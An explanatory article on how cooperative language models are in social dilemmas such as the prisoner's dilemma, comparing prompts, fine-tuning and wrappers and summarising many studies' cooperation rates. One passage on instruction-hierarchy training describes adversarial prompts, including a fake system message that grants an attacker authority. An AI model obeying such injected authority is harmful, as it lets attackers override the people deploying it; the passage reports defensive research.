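# How stable are cooperative dispositions in language models: instructions compared with training

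## What is a cooperative disposition, and how can a language model be given one?

A cooperative disposition is a tendency, across a range of situations, to choose actions that benefit others or the group when selfish actions would benefit the chooser more. Economists and psychologists have long studied this tendency in people. Researchers now also study it in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because companies deploy these models as agents that act on someone's behalf. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) lists budget allocation, shared computing power and negotiations over common resources among the settings where such agents interact.

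A developer or a user can make a model more cooperative by instructing it to cooperate, by putting program code around its decisions, or by training that changes the model itself. Getting a model to cooperate is fairly easy in a test that puts little pressure on it. That cooperation may not last once a partner exploits it or selfish choices start to bring better results, and whether it lasts may depend on which method produced it.

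The words "across a range of situations" matter in the definition. Suppose a group of models is prompted to jointly raise a certain sum over a fixed number of rounds. An equal split is easy to work out from the prompt, and a model that contributes its share will look cooperative even if neither the other players nor the stakes affected its choice. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* describes a way to address this problem by varying the risk the group faces and checking whether contributions change. Measured as a trait, the disposition differs widely between models, with a 48-fold difference in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

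### The games

Most experiments use social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all act selfishly. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation tried it out in 1950 by having colleagues play it a hundred times in a row; the story about two prisoners came later, from Albert Tucker. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A common set of payoffs is this:

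| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| A defects | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A does better by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, but if both defect they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Other numbers in the same order produce the same dilemma. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) uses 4, 3, 1 and 0, while *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 3, 2, 1 and 0. Many definitions also require mutual cooperation to give each player at least the average of the two unequal payoffs (here 3 against 2.5), so that players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

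In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly, so they can practice reciprocity by cooperating with those who cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those who defect. The simplest form of reciprocity is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 30 points each. If one player always cooperates and the other always defects, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 50. Against the same defector, a tit-for-tat player earns nothing in the first round and then defects for the other nine, so it finishes with 9 points and the defector with 14.

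Tit-for-tat still loses to a player who always defects, 9 to 14. But while constant defection raises a player's score from 30 to 50 against an unconditional cooperator, it lowers the score from 30 to 14 against tit-for-tat, so a partner who understands the strategy has a selfish reason to cooperate. That reason weakens if both players know when the game ends. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so a purely selfish player defects there. Cooperating in round nine then can't secure cooperation in round ten, so the player defects in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this problem by flipping a weighted coin after each round to decide whether another follows.

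In a public goods game, each member of a group chooses how much to contribute to a shared pot, which is then multiplied and divided equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player ends with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do, but a player who contributes nothing while the other two contribute ends with 2.

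### Where a disposition sits

The quickest way to set a disposition is a prompt. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and apart from its training it can use only the text in its context window, as the introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Deployers usually put their standing instructions in a system prompt, a block of text ahead of the conversation. To encourage cooperation, researchers have told models to adopt a prosocial persona or have referred to the long term. An instructed disposition of this kind is quick to write and delete, and it shares the context with later text, such as the partner's moves or a user's arguments. Models also tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of a long context than to its middle, so an instruction's position can matter as well as its wording.

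Fine-tuning instead puts the disposition in the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that hold what the network has learned. This further training of an existing model uses example answers (supervised fine-tuning), preferred and rejected answers (preference optimisation) or rewards (reinforcement learning). Tennant and colleagues used rewards to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, while it played the iterated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat or another learning model. In one version, the model received a penalty whenever it defected against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round, and any other legal move scored zero. In another, the reward was the two players' combined points. The training prompt asked which action would "achieve the highest possible score in points" and didn't ask the model to cooperate. The pressure towards restraint came from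 the rewards.

The rule penalizes betrayal but doesn't require retaliation, so tit-for-tat and cooperating with everyone both avoid the penalty. Models described as "trained to be cooperative" can therefore follow quite different strategies.

A decision wrapper is program code around a model that splits, rewrites or checks its decisions. Engineers also call it scaffolding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the wider layer of code that builds prompts, processes answers and calls tools. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) compares a wrapper with prompting and fine-tuning as ways to implement surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something the agent's owner does not care about. The wrapper calls the model in separate contexts to classify the situation,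 rewrite it if necessary, and decide. The final call can omit the policy and the original wording so that neither influences the decision.

A wrapper for the prisoner's dilemma could be even simpler. It could call the model once to determine whether the partner defected in the last round, then use ordinary code to submit the tit-for-tat reply. The disposition is in the code, which chooses the move and cannot be persuaded by an eloquent partner. The weak point is instead the model's reading of the situation, because the code will submit the wrong move if the model mistakes a defection for cooperation.

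Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Each token passes through the network's layers as a long list of numbers, and an operator can add a chosen direction to those numbers, such as the average difference between the network's activity on cooperative text and on selfish text. This changes neither the prompt nor the weights, so the disposition lasts only while the operator keeps applying the intervention. Outsiders cannot normally steer a closed model this way because they cannot access its internal activity.

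Tewolde and colleagues object that prompting and fine-tuning both depend on users or developers wanting a cooperative agent. They prefer to change the game, for example with contracts that redistribute the payoffs, so that even a selfish player does best by cooperating. That may well be the better policy in some markets, but it produces cooperation without a cooperative disposition, and the cooperation can disappear when the contract ends.

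### Prompts depend on training

The difference between instruction and training is one of degree. A base model, trained only to predict text, treats an instruction as text to continue, so it may follow a request to cooperate with more sentences like it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) changed this for GPT-3 by fine-tuning it with human preferences as the reward. The resulting InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3 but followed explicit constraints more reliably. An instruction to cooperate affects a model's behavior because earlier training taught the model to act on instructions.

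More training can also make the same instruction harder to override. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow instructions from system messages, developers, users and tool outputs, in that order of priority. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only where it is compatible with the ones above. If the system prompt prescribes tit-for-tat and a user types "defect every round", the model should keep playing tit-for-tat. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against human testers who adapted their attacks as they went. The training tasks were things like keeping a PIN secret or producing output in a fixed format, so it is only a reasonable guess that robustness would improve as much for an instruction to cooperate.

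Nearly all models in use combine a developer's training with a deployer's prompt. Anthropic distinguishes between itself, the operators who build products on its Claude models, and end users, and describes how Claude should help each. OpenAI has a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply. The text used in training can be much longer than the prompt. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put Anthropic's description of Claude's values at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of Claude Opus 4.5's published system prompt. Anthropic uses that document in training. This approach is related to character training, which fine-tunes a model towards a described personality.

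This complicates any experiment that compares instructions with training. A released model already has a default disposition from its earlier training, meaning the way it behaves when nobody has told it how cooperative to be. Experimenters who add a system prompt or fine-tune the model are testing the effect of that change on top of the default. The same prompt may therefore hold on one company's model and fail on another's for reasons that have little to do with the prompt.

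### Stability and retention

A disposition is stable if it persists under pressure. One source of pressure is an exploitative opponent, who gains at the expense of a partner that keeps cooperating. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was cooperative enough at its low reasoning setting for agents trained to maximize their own score to exploit it. Another source is a change in incentives, which doesn't require a hostile partner. The experimenter raises the payoff for defecting, or lowers the payoff for mutual cooperation, and checks whether the model's choices change.

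Long interactions can also reduce cooperation, though not in every model. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the length of the history that models received. In the prisoner's dilemma, without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99.1% of the time with a history length of 1 and 25.3% with a length of 80. The decline was uneven (58.9% at 10, then 71.4% at 20), and the results at 40 varied widely between runs. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, stayed at 100% throughout.

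Adversarial prompts are texts written to override the model's instructions or training. One attack that Guo and colleagues tested inserts a fake system message that gives the attacker authority. An exploiter in a game uses moves rather than adversarial prompts, although a partner who can send messages may use both.

A cooperative disposition can be stable without being unconditional. Piche and colleagues define an agent as robust against exploitation if it stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in only one round out of ten against the permanent defector. An experimenter who recorded only the cooperation rate would report a drop from 100% with a cooperative partner to 10%. But the strategy follows the same rule in all ten rounds, so its reciprocal disposition is stable and the rate falls only because the partner is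 different.

It helps to record two cooperation rates: how often the model cooperates after its partner has cooperated, and how often after its partner has defected. The rates are 100% and 0% for tit-for-tat, and both are 100% for an unconditional cooperator. The two strategies look identical when partners always cooperate, so an overall rate of 100% can't by itself show which one a model follows. Unconditional cooperation also has a drawback for the group. Tewolde and colleagues class players who always cooperate as "second-order free riders" because they leave the burden of punishing defectors to others.

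Comparing methods also requires a measure of retention, the share of a disposition's effect that remains under pressure. The effect is the difference in behavior between a model with the disposition and the same model without it. In a hypothetical example, an instruction raises a model's cooperation from 40% to 90% in calm conditions, an effect of 50 points. Under pressure, the model cooperates 30% of the time without the instruction and 50% with it, an effect of 20 points. Retention is therefore 20/50, or 40%.

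retention = (50 − 30) / (90 − 40) = 20 / 50 = 0.4

Ten of the 40 points between 90% and 50% come from the fall in the model's default from 40% to 30%, so comparing 90% with 50% directly would overstate how much of its effect the instruction lost. Calculating retention takes all four numbers, so it can't be done for a study that has no uninstructed or untrained comparison under pressure. It also can't be done for a model that already cooperates 100% of the time in calm conditions without instruction, like Llama-3.3-70B in the experiment above, because an instruction to cooperate could add nothing and the calculation would mean dividing by zero. For a reciprocal disposition, the percentages should count how often the model follows the reciprocal rule, since that rule may require it to cooperate less with a defector.

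## How cooperative are models that have been told nothing about cooperating?

To measure what an instruction or a round of training adds, an experimenter needs to know how the model behaves without it. In an early study, *Nicer than Humans* (2024), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that defected at various rates. All three models cooperated at least as much as a typical human player, according to a summary by van Duijn and colleagues, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving of opponents that defected only occasionally. Those models are several versions out of date, and some of their successors hardly cooperate.

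### Rates from 1.5% to 71.5%

Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports 51,906 trials in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. The cooperation rates come from ten of those games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. A typical game lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the rules, the payoffs in words, the number of rounds and the history so far. Affonso used no system prompt and replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters such as J and F, so that a model couldn't choose an action because its name sounded nicer.

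GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated 1.5% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Anthropic's other three large models were within three percentage points of Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 56.8% of the time, GPT-5.4 48.4% and DeepSeek V3 31.0%.

Affonso sets these rates beside a human average of about 37%, but that figure comes from people who played the prisoner's dilemma once. People cooperate more when they keep the same partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), they cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when the experimenters shuffled partners. Against the higher figure, only the large Claude models look clearly more cooperative than people, and the best Gemini models are about level. (The games and opponents differed, so this is a loose comparison.)

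The ten games also differ in how clearly they test cooperation. In Affonso's "harsh" prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 7 points and the partner gets 0, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would each get from steady cooperation. In the El Farol bar game, going to the bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of the players go. The players have to split between going and staying home, and it's hard to say what cooperation means in that game.

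### What models do after a defection

Because an overall rate depends heavily on who the partners were, Affonso also calculated each model's two conditional rates (100% and 0% for tit-for-tat). These are the results for six of the models, with Affonso's label for each type of player:

| Model | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
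| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% | Weak reciprocator |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

None of the 25 models behaved like an unconditional cooperator. The most forgiving, Ministral 14B, cooperated after 24.1% of defections. So the most cooperative models were fairly close to tit-for-tat by default, at least with this prompt. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionist ones. A partner's reputation made a smaller difference (61.9% cooperation when it was good, 41.5% when it was bad), and the partner's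 emotions made no reliable difference overall.

The two rates don't fully support the label "grudge-holder". Affonso likens these models to grim trigger, a strategy that defects forever after a single betrayal, but a 0.3% rate of cooperation after defection also fits tit-for-tat, which never cooperates straight after a defection. The strategies differ in what they do once a partner who has defected cooperates again, and the two rates don't separate those rounds from others that follow cooperation. Affonso also applies the thresholds a little loosely. GPT-4.1, at 72.2% and 1.5%, meets the stated criteria for a grudge-holder but is listed as a strict reciprocator.

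The conditional rates also help with a comparison that the overall rates distort. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, cooperated 39.8% of the time, and Affonso takes the gap of more than 30 points between it and the larger Claude models as consistent with cooperation increasing with a model's capacity. But Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds and Haiku's in only 50%. If Haiku kept its own two rates (68.5% and 5.1%) and met partners as cooperative as Opus's, its cooperation after the first round would be

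0.72 × 68.5% + 0.28 × 5.1% ≈ 51%

where its actual figure was about 37%. Opus's was about 68%, so the gap would shrink from 31 points to 17. This is rough, because the models partly create their own company: a tit-for-tat partner cooperates with whoever cooperates with it. Still, the design gave them different company from the start. Affonso's nine frontier models, the large and expensive ones, played only against scripted strategies, while the other 16 also played against one another, GPT-5 Nano included.

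### Large changes between versions

The cooperation rate of OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). The rate for its even smaller Nano models fell from 15.1% to 1.5%. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 28.5% (2.5 Flash) and then 56.8% (3 Flash). All of these models played under the same design. The rate at which models answered cooperation with cooperation also changed, from 67.2% for GPT-4o Mini to 10.5% for GPT-5 Mini, so less cooperative partners can't explain the drop.

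Affonso's headline figure for OpenAI is a 33-fold decline in cooperation, but it compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which differ in size as well as version. Within the Mini line, the decline is eightfold. Affonso is also mistaken in warning that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, since defection less than doubles, from about 50% to about 94%. The underlying worry is still sound, because a company that tested the older model and then upgraded would find that its agent now almost never returned a favor.

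The larger models don't follow either trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%, while the rate fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Affonso calls the developer's identity the dominant predictor of cooperation, and Anthropic's models did average 55.2%, against 32.2% for Google's and 28.3% for OpenAI's. But the rates for OpenAI's models spanned 52 points, almost twice the gap between Anthropic's average and OpenAI's. Anthropic's models look more consistent partly because Affonso tested only versions 4.5 and 4.6, so a long drift would be hard to see.

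An experiment on instructions needs a baseline from the exact model version under test. That baseline also limits how large an effect the experiment can find. An instruction to return cooperation could raise Opus 4.6's 92.8% by at most about seven points, but it could raise GPT-5 Nano's 2.1% by up to about 98. The same wording could therefore appear to have little effect on one model and a large effect on the other.

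The figures for individual frontier models are less certain than the broad pattern. Each model played one trial per combination of game and opponent, which left 56 to 90 cooperation trials per model. Opus 4.6's 95% confidence interval runs from 63.8% to 79.3%, so the order of the four large Claude models is not meaningful. A more serious limitation is that Affonso registered prompt variations, including different cover stories, stated goals and personalities, but did not run them at scale. Nobody can tell from this dataset how much of the 48-fold difference would remain if the prompt were rewritten.

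The same model can apparently cooperate very little or almost fully, depending on the game and how the experimenter describes it. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 19.9% of the time here, yet *The Memory Curse* recorded 100% for it in another version of the prisoner's dilemma. In a public goods game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), it contributed an average of 18.71 of its 20 tokens.

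### One-shot games and the stated goal

Tewolde and colleagues measured a very different baseline from Affonso's for their CoopEval benchmark. They had models play four dilemmas once each: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other. The recent models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B) defected almost every time. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed nothing in roughly 80% of cases. Average payoffs were 7% on a scale where 0% represents universal defection and 100% represents universal cooperation.

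Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which repeated the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. All but GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

The choice of models can't explain the conflict with Affonso, because two models appear in both studies. In Affonso's games, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 69.0% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in the first round of every one of its ten-round games, before any partner had acted, so the difference has to come from the games or the prompts. Affonso's models were told that more rounds would follow. Tewolde and colleagues told theirs that their objective was "to maximize your total points", an instruction that doesn't appear in Affonso's example prompt.

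| | Told to maximize own points | No goal stated |
|---|---|---|
| **One round** | Near-total defection in recent models (Tewolde and colleagues; Kundu and colleagues) | Not run in these studies |
| **Many rounds** | Payoffs at 59% of the possible gain (Tewolde and colleagues) | Cooperation from 1.5% to 71.5% (Affonso) |

Tewolde and colleagues added further rounds while keeping the same goal and models, so the left-hand column isolates the effect of repetition. Payoffs rose from 7% of the possible gain to 59%. The increase was largest in the two-player games where one partner can easily respond to the other, with payoffs rising from 10% to 77% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 9% to 89% in the trust game. In the public goods game, payoffs reached only 33%. Defecting now can reduce a model's points later, so even a model that aims only to maximize its own points has a reason to cooperate.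 This alone could produce much of the cooperation that Affonso observed.

Repetition probably doesn't produce all of this cooperation, because several of Affonso's models still cooperated in the final round, when no later round could reward them. Repetition also doesn't affect every model this way. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Qwen cooperated in every round whether or not its partners changed, and Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% with fixed partners to 88% with changing ones.

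The effect of the goal is harder to determine. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested it directly, but in a different game. Six copies of a model start with 40 units each and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120 units, they lose everything they have kept, with a probability stated in the prompt. When that probability is zero, a contribution protects nobody and only costs the player money. With a neutrally worded prompt and no goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 still contributed 18.0 units at zero risk, and Google's newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 19.9. With "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff" added to the prompt, contributions dropped to 0.3 and 1.4 units, respectively.

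At a 90% risk of loss, the same sentence changed almost nothing. Both models still contributed about 20 units, an equal share of the target, which makes sense because contributing can be the selfish choice at that risk. Models reacted to the sentence quite differently, though. GPT-5.6 Luna already contributed almost nothing at zero risk, and with the goal stated it gave 7.7 units at a 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%. Grok 4.20 still contributed more than 36 of its 40 units at every risk level tested with the goal stated (0%, 10% and 90%).

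A single sentence about the goal can therefore remove a habit of contributing, so the instruction to maximize points probably accounts for some of the defection in CoopEval. This isn't proof, because giving to a pool that protects nobody is closer to habit than to generosity, and a model might drop that habit but still give something up for a partner who would benefit.

Telling a model to maximize its own points indirectly tells it how cooperative to be, so the near-total defection in CoopEval shows that recent models competently follow a selfish instruction, rather than how they behave by default. Affonso's prompt comes closer to giving no instruction about cooperation, but cooperating in a repeated game often earns more points, so a purely selfish player might do it too. A one-shot dilemma with no stated goal would separate self-interest from willingness to sacrifice points for a partner,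 but that cell in the table is empty. Until someone tests current models in that setting, the extent of any such willingness is uncertain.

Even the near-total defection is easy to reverse. Kundu and colleagues kept the single round and the instruction to maximize points, but added a line telling each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own. At 100% similarity, six of the nine models cooperated every time. Their written reasoning still focused on their own payoff, arguing that cooperating brings more points if the other player will make the same choice. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when the prompt mentioned only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

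### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues proposed that low cooperation also stems from a tendency to free-ride among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They put seven copies of a model into a 15-round public goods game without stating a goal. Each copy received 20 tokens a round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. In a group of seven, a player gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each token contributed. Before contributing, each player chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions.

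| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of choices at 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.88 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.34 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.57 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.07 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.28 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.3% |

The reasoning models (the last five rows) contributed less than the others. Within o3-mini, however, average contributions rose with the amount of reasoning, which fits poorly with the idea that reasoning itself causes selfishness. Free-riding was also much more common at the high setting, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of it, and one of o1-preview. The models are also harder to compare because they chose different groups. Llama-3.3-70B joined the group with sanctions 99.6%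 of the time, and o1-mini 28.0%. Members of that group could spend one token to take three from somebody else, so models may have contributed just to avoid being punished.

Later evidence mostly counts against a general effect of reasoning on cooperation. When Affonso turned on reasoning mode in two models, cooperation barely changed, going from 39.8% to 39.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 28.5% to 26.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek V3, at 36.6% against 31.0%. In CoopEval's one-shot games, Gemini 3 Flash defected both with and without reasoning, and Qwen3-30B, which isn't a reasoning model, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train both reasoning and non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models produced earlier.

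If they are right, the earlier difference between GPT-4o and o1-mini may have come more from how OpenAI trained the two models than from their reasoning during the game. Switching reasoning on and off within one model is a cleaner test, and it made a difference of two points or less.

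## Does an instruction to cooperate hold against an opponent who exploits it?

An instruction to cooperate can fail in two ways when the partner is an exploiter. The model can stop following it and become as selfish as it would have been without the instruction, even towards partners who would return its cooperation. Or the model can follow it too literally and keep cooperating while the opponent collects the gains. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a model that cooperates with a permanent defector loses one point per round compared with mutual defection, and the defector gains four.

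Retaliation also lowers cooperation with a defector, so the model's behavior towards cooperative partners has to show whether the instruction has stopped working.

### Strategies written in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma instead of choosing a move each round. They specified an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, and each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude under each of three prompt styles. GPT-4o then turned each strategy into a Python program, and the programs played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds.

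Such a program can react to its opponent's earlier moves, but its rules stay the same throughout the match. The model uses the instruction only once, to write the strategy, and makes no decisions during the match. The experiment therefore shows what models take "cooperative" to mean, but it can't show whether they would keep following the instruction if they had to make 1,000 fresh decisions.

Most of the cooperative strategies opened with cooperation and then broadly followed tit-for-tat. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated in practically every round with one another and in 37% of rounds with aggressive strategies. The aggressive strategies still scored more in those matches, with 2.09 points a round to the cooperative strategies' 1.55, but they would have earned about 3 by cooperating.

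Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table gives average points per round, and its first two rows are from Willis and colleagues. The last two columns list the cooperative strategy's score first.

| Model | Two cooperative strategies | Cooperative v. aggressive, game-theory prompt | Cooperative v. aggressive, real-world prompt |
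|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 1.55 v. 2.09 | 2.08 v. 2.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.99 | 1.41 v. 1.42 | 2.02 v. 2.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.98 | 1.89 v. 1.89 | 1.51 v. 1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.00 | 1.24 v. 1.24 | 0.99 v. 1.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.00 | 2.40 v. 2.40 | 1.70 v. 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3.00 | 1.07 v. 1.08 | 2.39 v. 2.40 |

Under the game-theory prompt, the newer models' cooperative strategies lost at most 0.005 points a round to the aggressive ones, or five points over 1,000 rounds. A player loses that much from a single unanswered betrayal, and tit-for-tat never loses more than that to a defector.

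The real-world prompt described a situation such as a trade negotiation and avoided the language of game theory. The model wrote a strategy for that situation, then adapted it to the game. Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperative strategies earned 0.99 points a round against aggressive ones, slightly less than they would have earned by always defecting. They also did poorly (1.47 against 2.29) when the model had critiqued and rewritten its game-theory strategies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also became easier to exploit under the real-world prompt, while GPT-5.4 Mini did not. A deployed agent is more likely to face a negotiation than a payoff table, so the real-world results are probably the better guide to practice. The comparison between companies is less reliable, because Zúñiga Bolívar had each company's models code their own strategies, and a coding error could be mistaken for a disposition that is easy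 to exploit.

It is also unclear how much the word "cooperative" affected the strategies. The neutral strategies behaved almost identically to the cooperative ones in most conditions, and two neutral GPT-4o strategies earned 2.99 points each. Willis and colleagues suggest that the models may have a cooperative bias even when asked to be neutral, or may not distinguish well between the two attitudes in this game. Either way, much of the resistance to exploitation seems to come from the strategies the models produce by default.

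### When a mistake looks like a betrayal

In some matches, Willis and colleagues gave every move a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, to represent errors in carrying out a decision. Under the game-theory prompt, two cooperative strategies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet each earned 2.07 points a round in these matches, down from 2.99 without errors. Most of the fall comes from retaliation, since two players who always tried to cooperate would still average 2.89 with the same errors. Between two tit-for-tat players, one accidental defection sets off a chain of reprisals, which lowers their average to 2.25 in a long match with errors, still more than Claude's strategies earned.

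Here the instruction to cooperate stopped producing cooperation even without an exploiter. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies were more forgiving and fell only to 2.62. Claude's fell to 2.51 under the real-world prompt, which helped it cope with accidents but made later models easier to exploit.

For the newer models, Zúñiga Bolívar reports the results of games with errors in a population of twelve players, four of each attitude. The players play one another, and the program repeatedly replaces a random player with a copy of another until only one attitude remains. High scorers are more likely to be copied. By chance alone, each attitude would take over in one third of runs. With the game-theory prompt and no errors, the aggressive attitude took over in 2% of runs for three of the models and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With errors, it took over in 14% of runs for GPT-5.4 Mini, 20% for Gemini 2.5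 Flash, 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Zúñiga Bolívar sees a hint that Claude has become more robust to errors. Averaged over three prompts, errors reduced cooperative takeovers by 6 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the difference between the models isn't statistically significant. The results for aggressive takeovers suggest the opposite, since errors raised them by 17 points for the newer model and 12 for the older one.

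A population can also lose its cooperative agents because their owners rewrite the instructions. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to simulate users who copy whichever setup earns their peers the most. Large groups ended up mostly selfish in all three games tested, including a public goods game. In groups of four, cooperation partly survived in two of the games. Size probably matters because a player in a large group can't withhold cooperation from a free rider without also withholding it from everyone else. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, either of which would slow the copying.

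### Characters that decide each round

An agent that makes a new choice each round has both the instruction and the record of its opponent's defections in context. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested this on three versions of GPT-3.5, which is now mainly of historical interest. They began each conversation by giving the model a role, such as a "selfless philanthropist" or a "ruthless equities trader". The model then played six rounds with a partner that always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat, opening with either cooperation or defection.

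| Role | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% |
| Cooperative | 62% |
| Control (neutral or no role) | 56% |
| Selfish | 41% |
| Competitive | 34% |

Averaged over all partners, the cooperative role raised the cooperation rate only 6 percentage points above the control, while the competitive role lowered it by 22. GPT-3.5 was already fairly cooperative, so the cooperative role could not raise the rate as much.

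In the cooperative role, the model did cooperate less with defectors. For the March 2023 version, the odds of cooperation with a permanent defector were about a quarter of the odds with a tit-for-tat partner that opened by cooperating. But the model cooperated with the permanent defector more than Phelps and Russell had predicted, as they expected it to stop after one round. It also did not reliably distinguish partners it could win back from those it could not. It did not cooperate significantly more with a tit-for-tat partner that opened by defecting than with a permanent defector, even though the tit-for-tat partner would have reciprocated cooperation.

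In the altruistic role, the two earlier versions of the model cooperated less with defectors, but the November 2023 version cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner. The later version may have followed its prompts more faithfully, since they described people devoted to helping others and one mentioned doing so "even at personal cost". A model that follows instructions more closely can therefore be easier to exploit when the instruction sets no limit on generosity.

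Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, found the opposite trend across larger steps between models. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a Big Five personality questionnaire. All three models scored between 4.2 and 4.3 out of 5 on agreeableness, compared with 3.66 for people. They then put each model's own scores into its prompt, with text that described a model at that level of agreeableness as "generally cooperative and trusting", and had it play ten rounds against fixed strategies.

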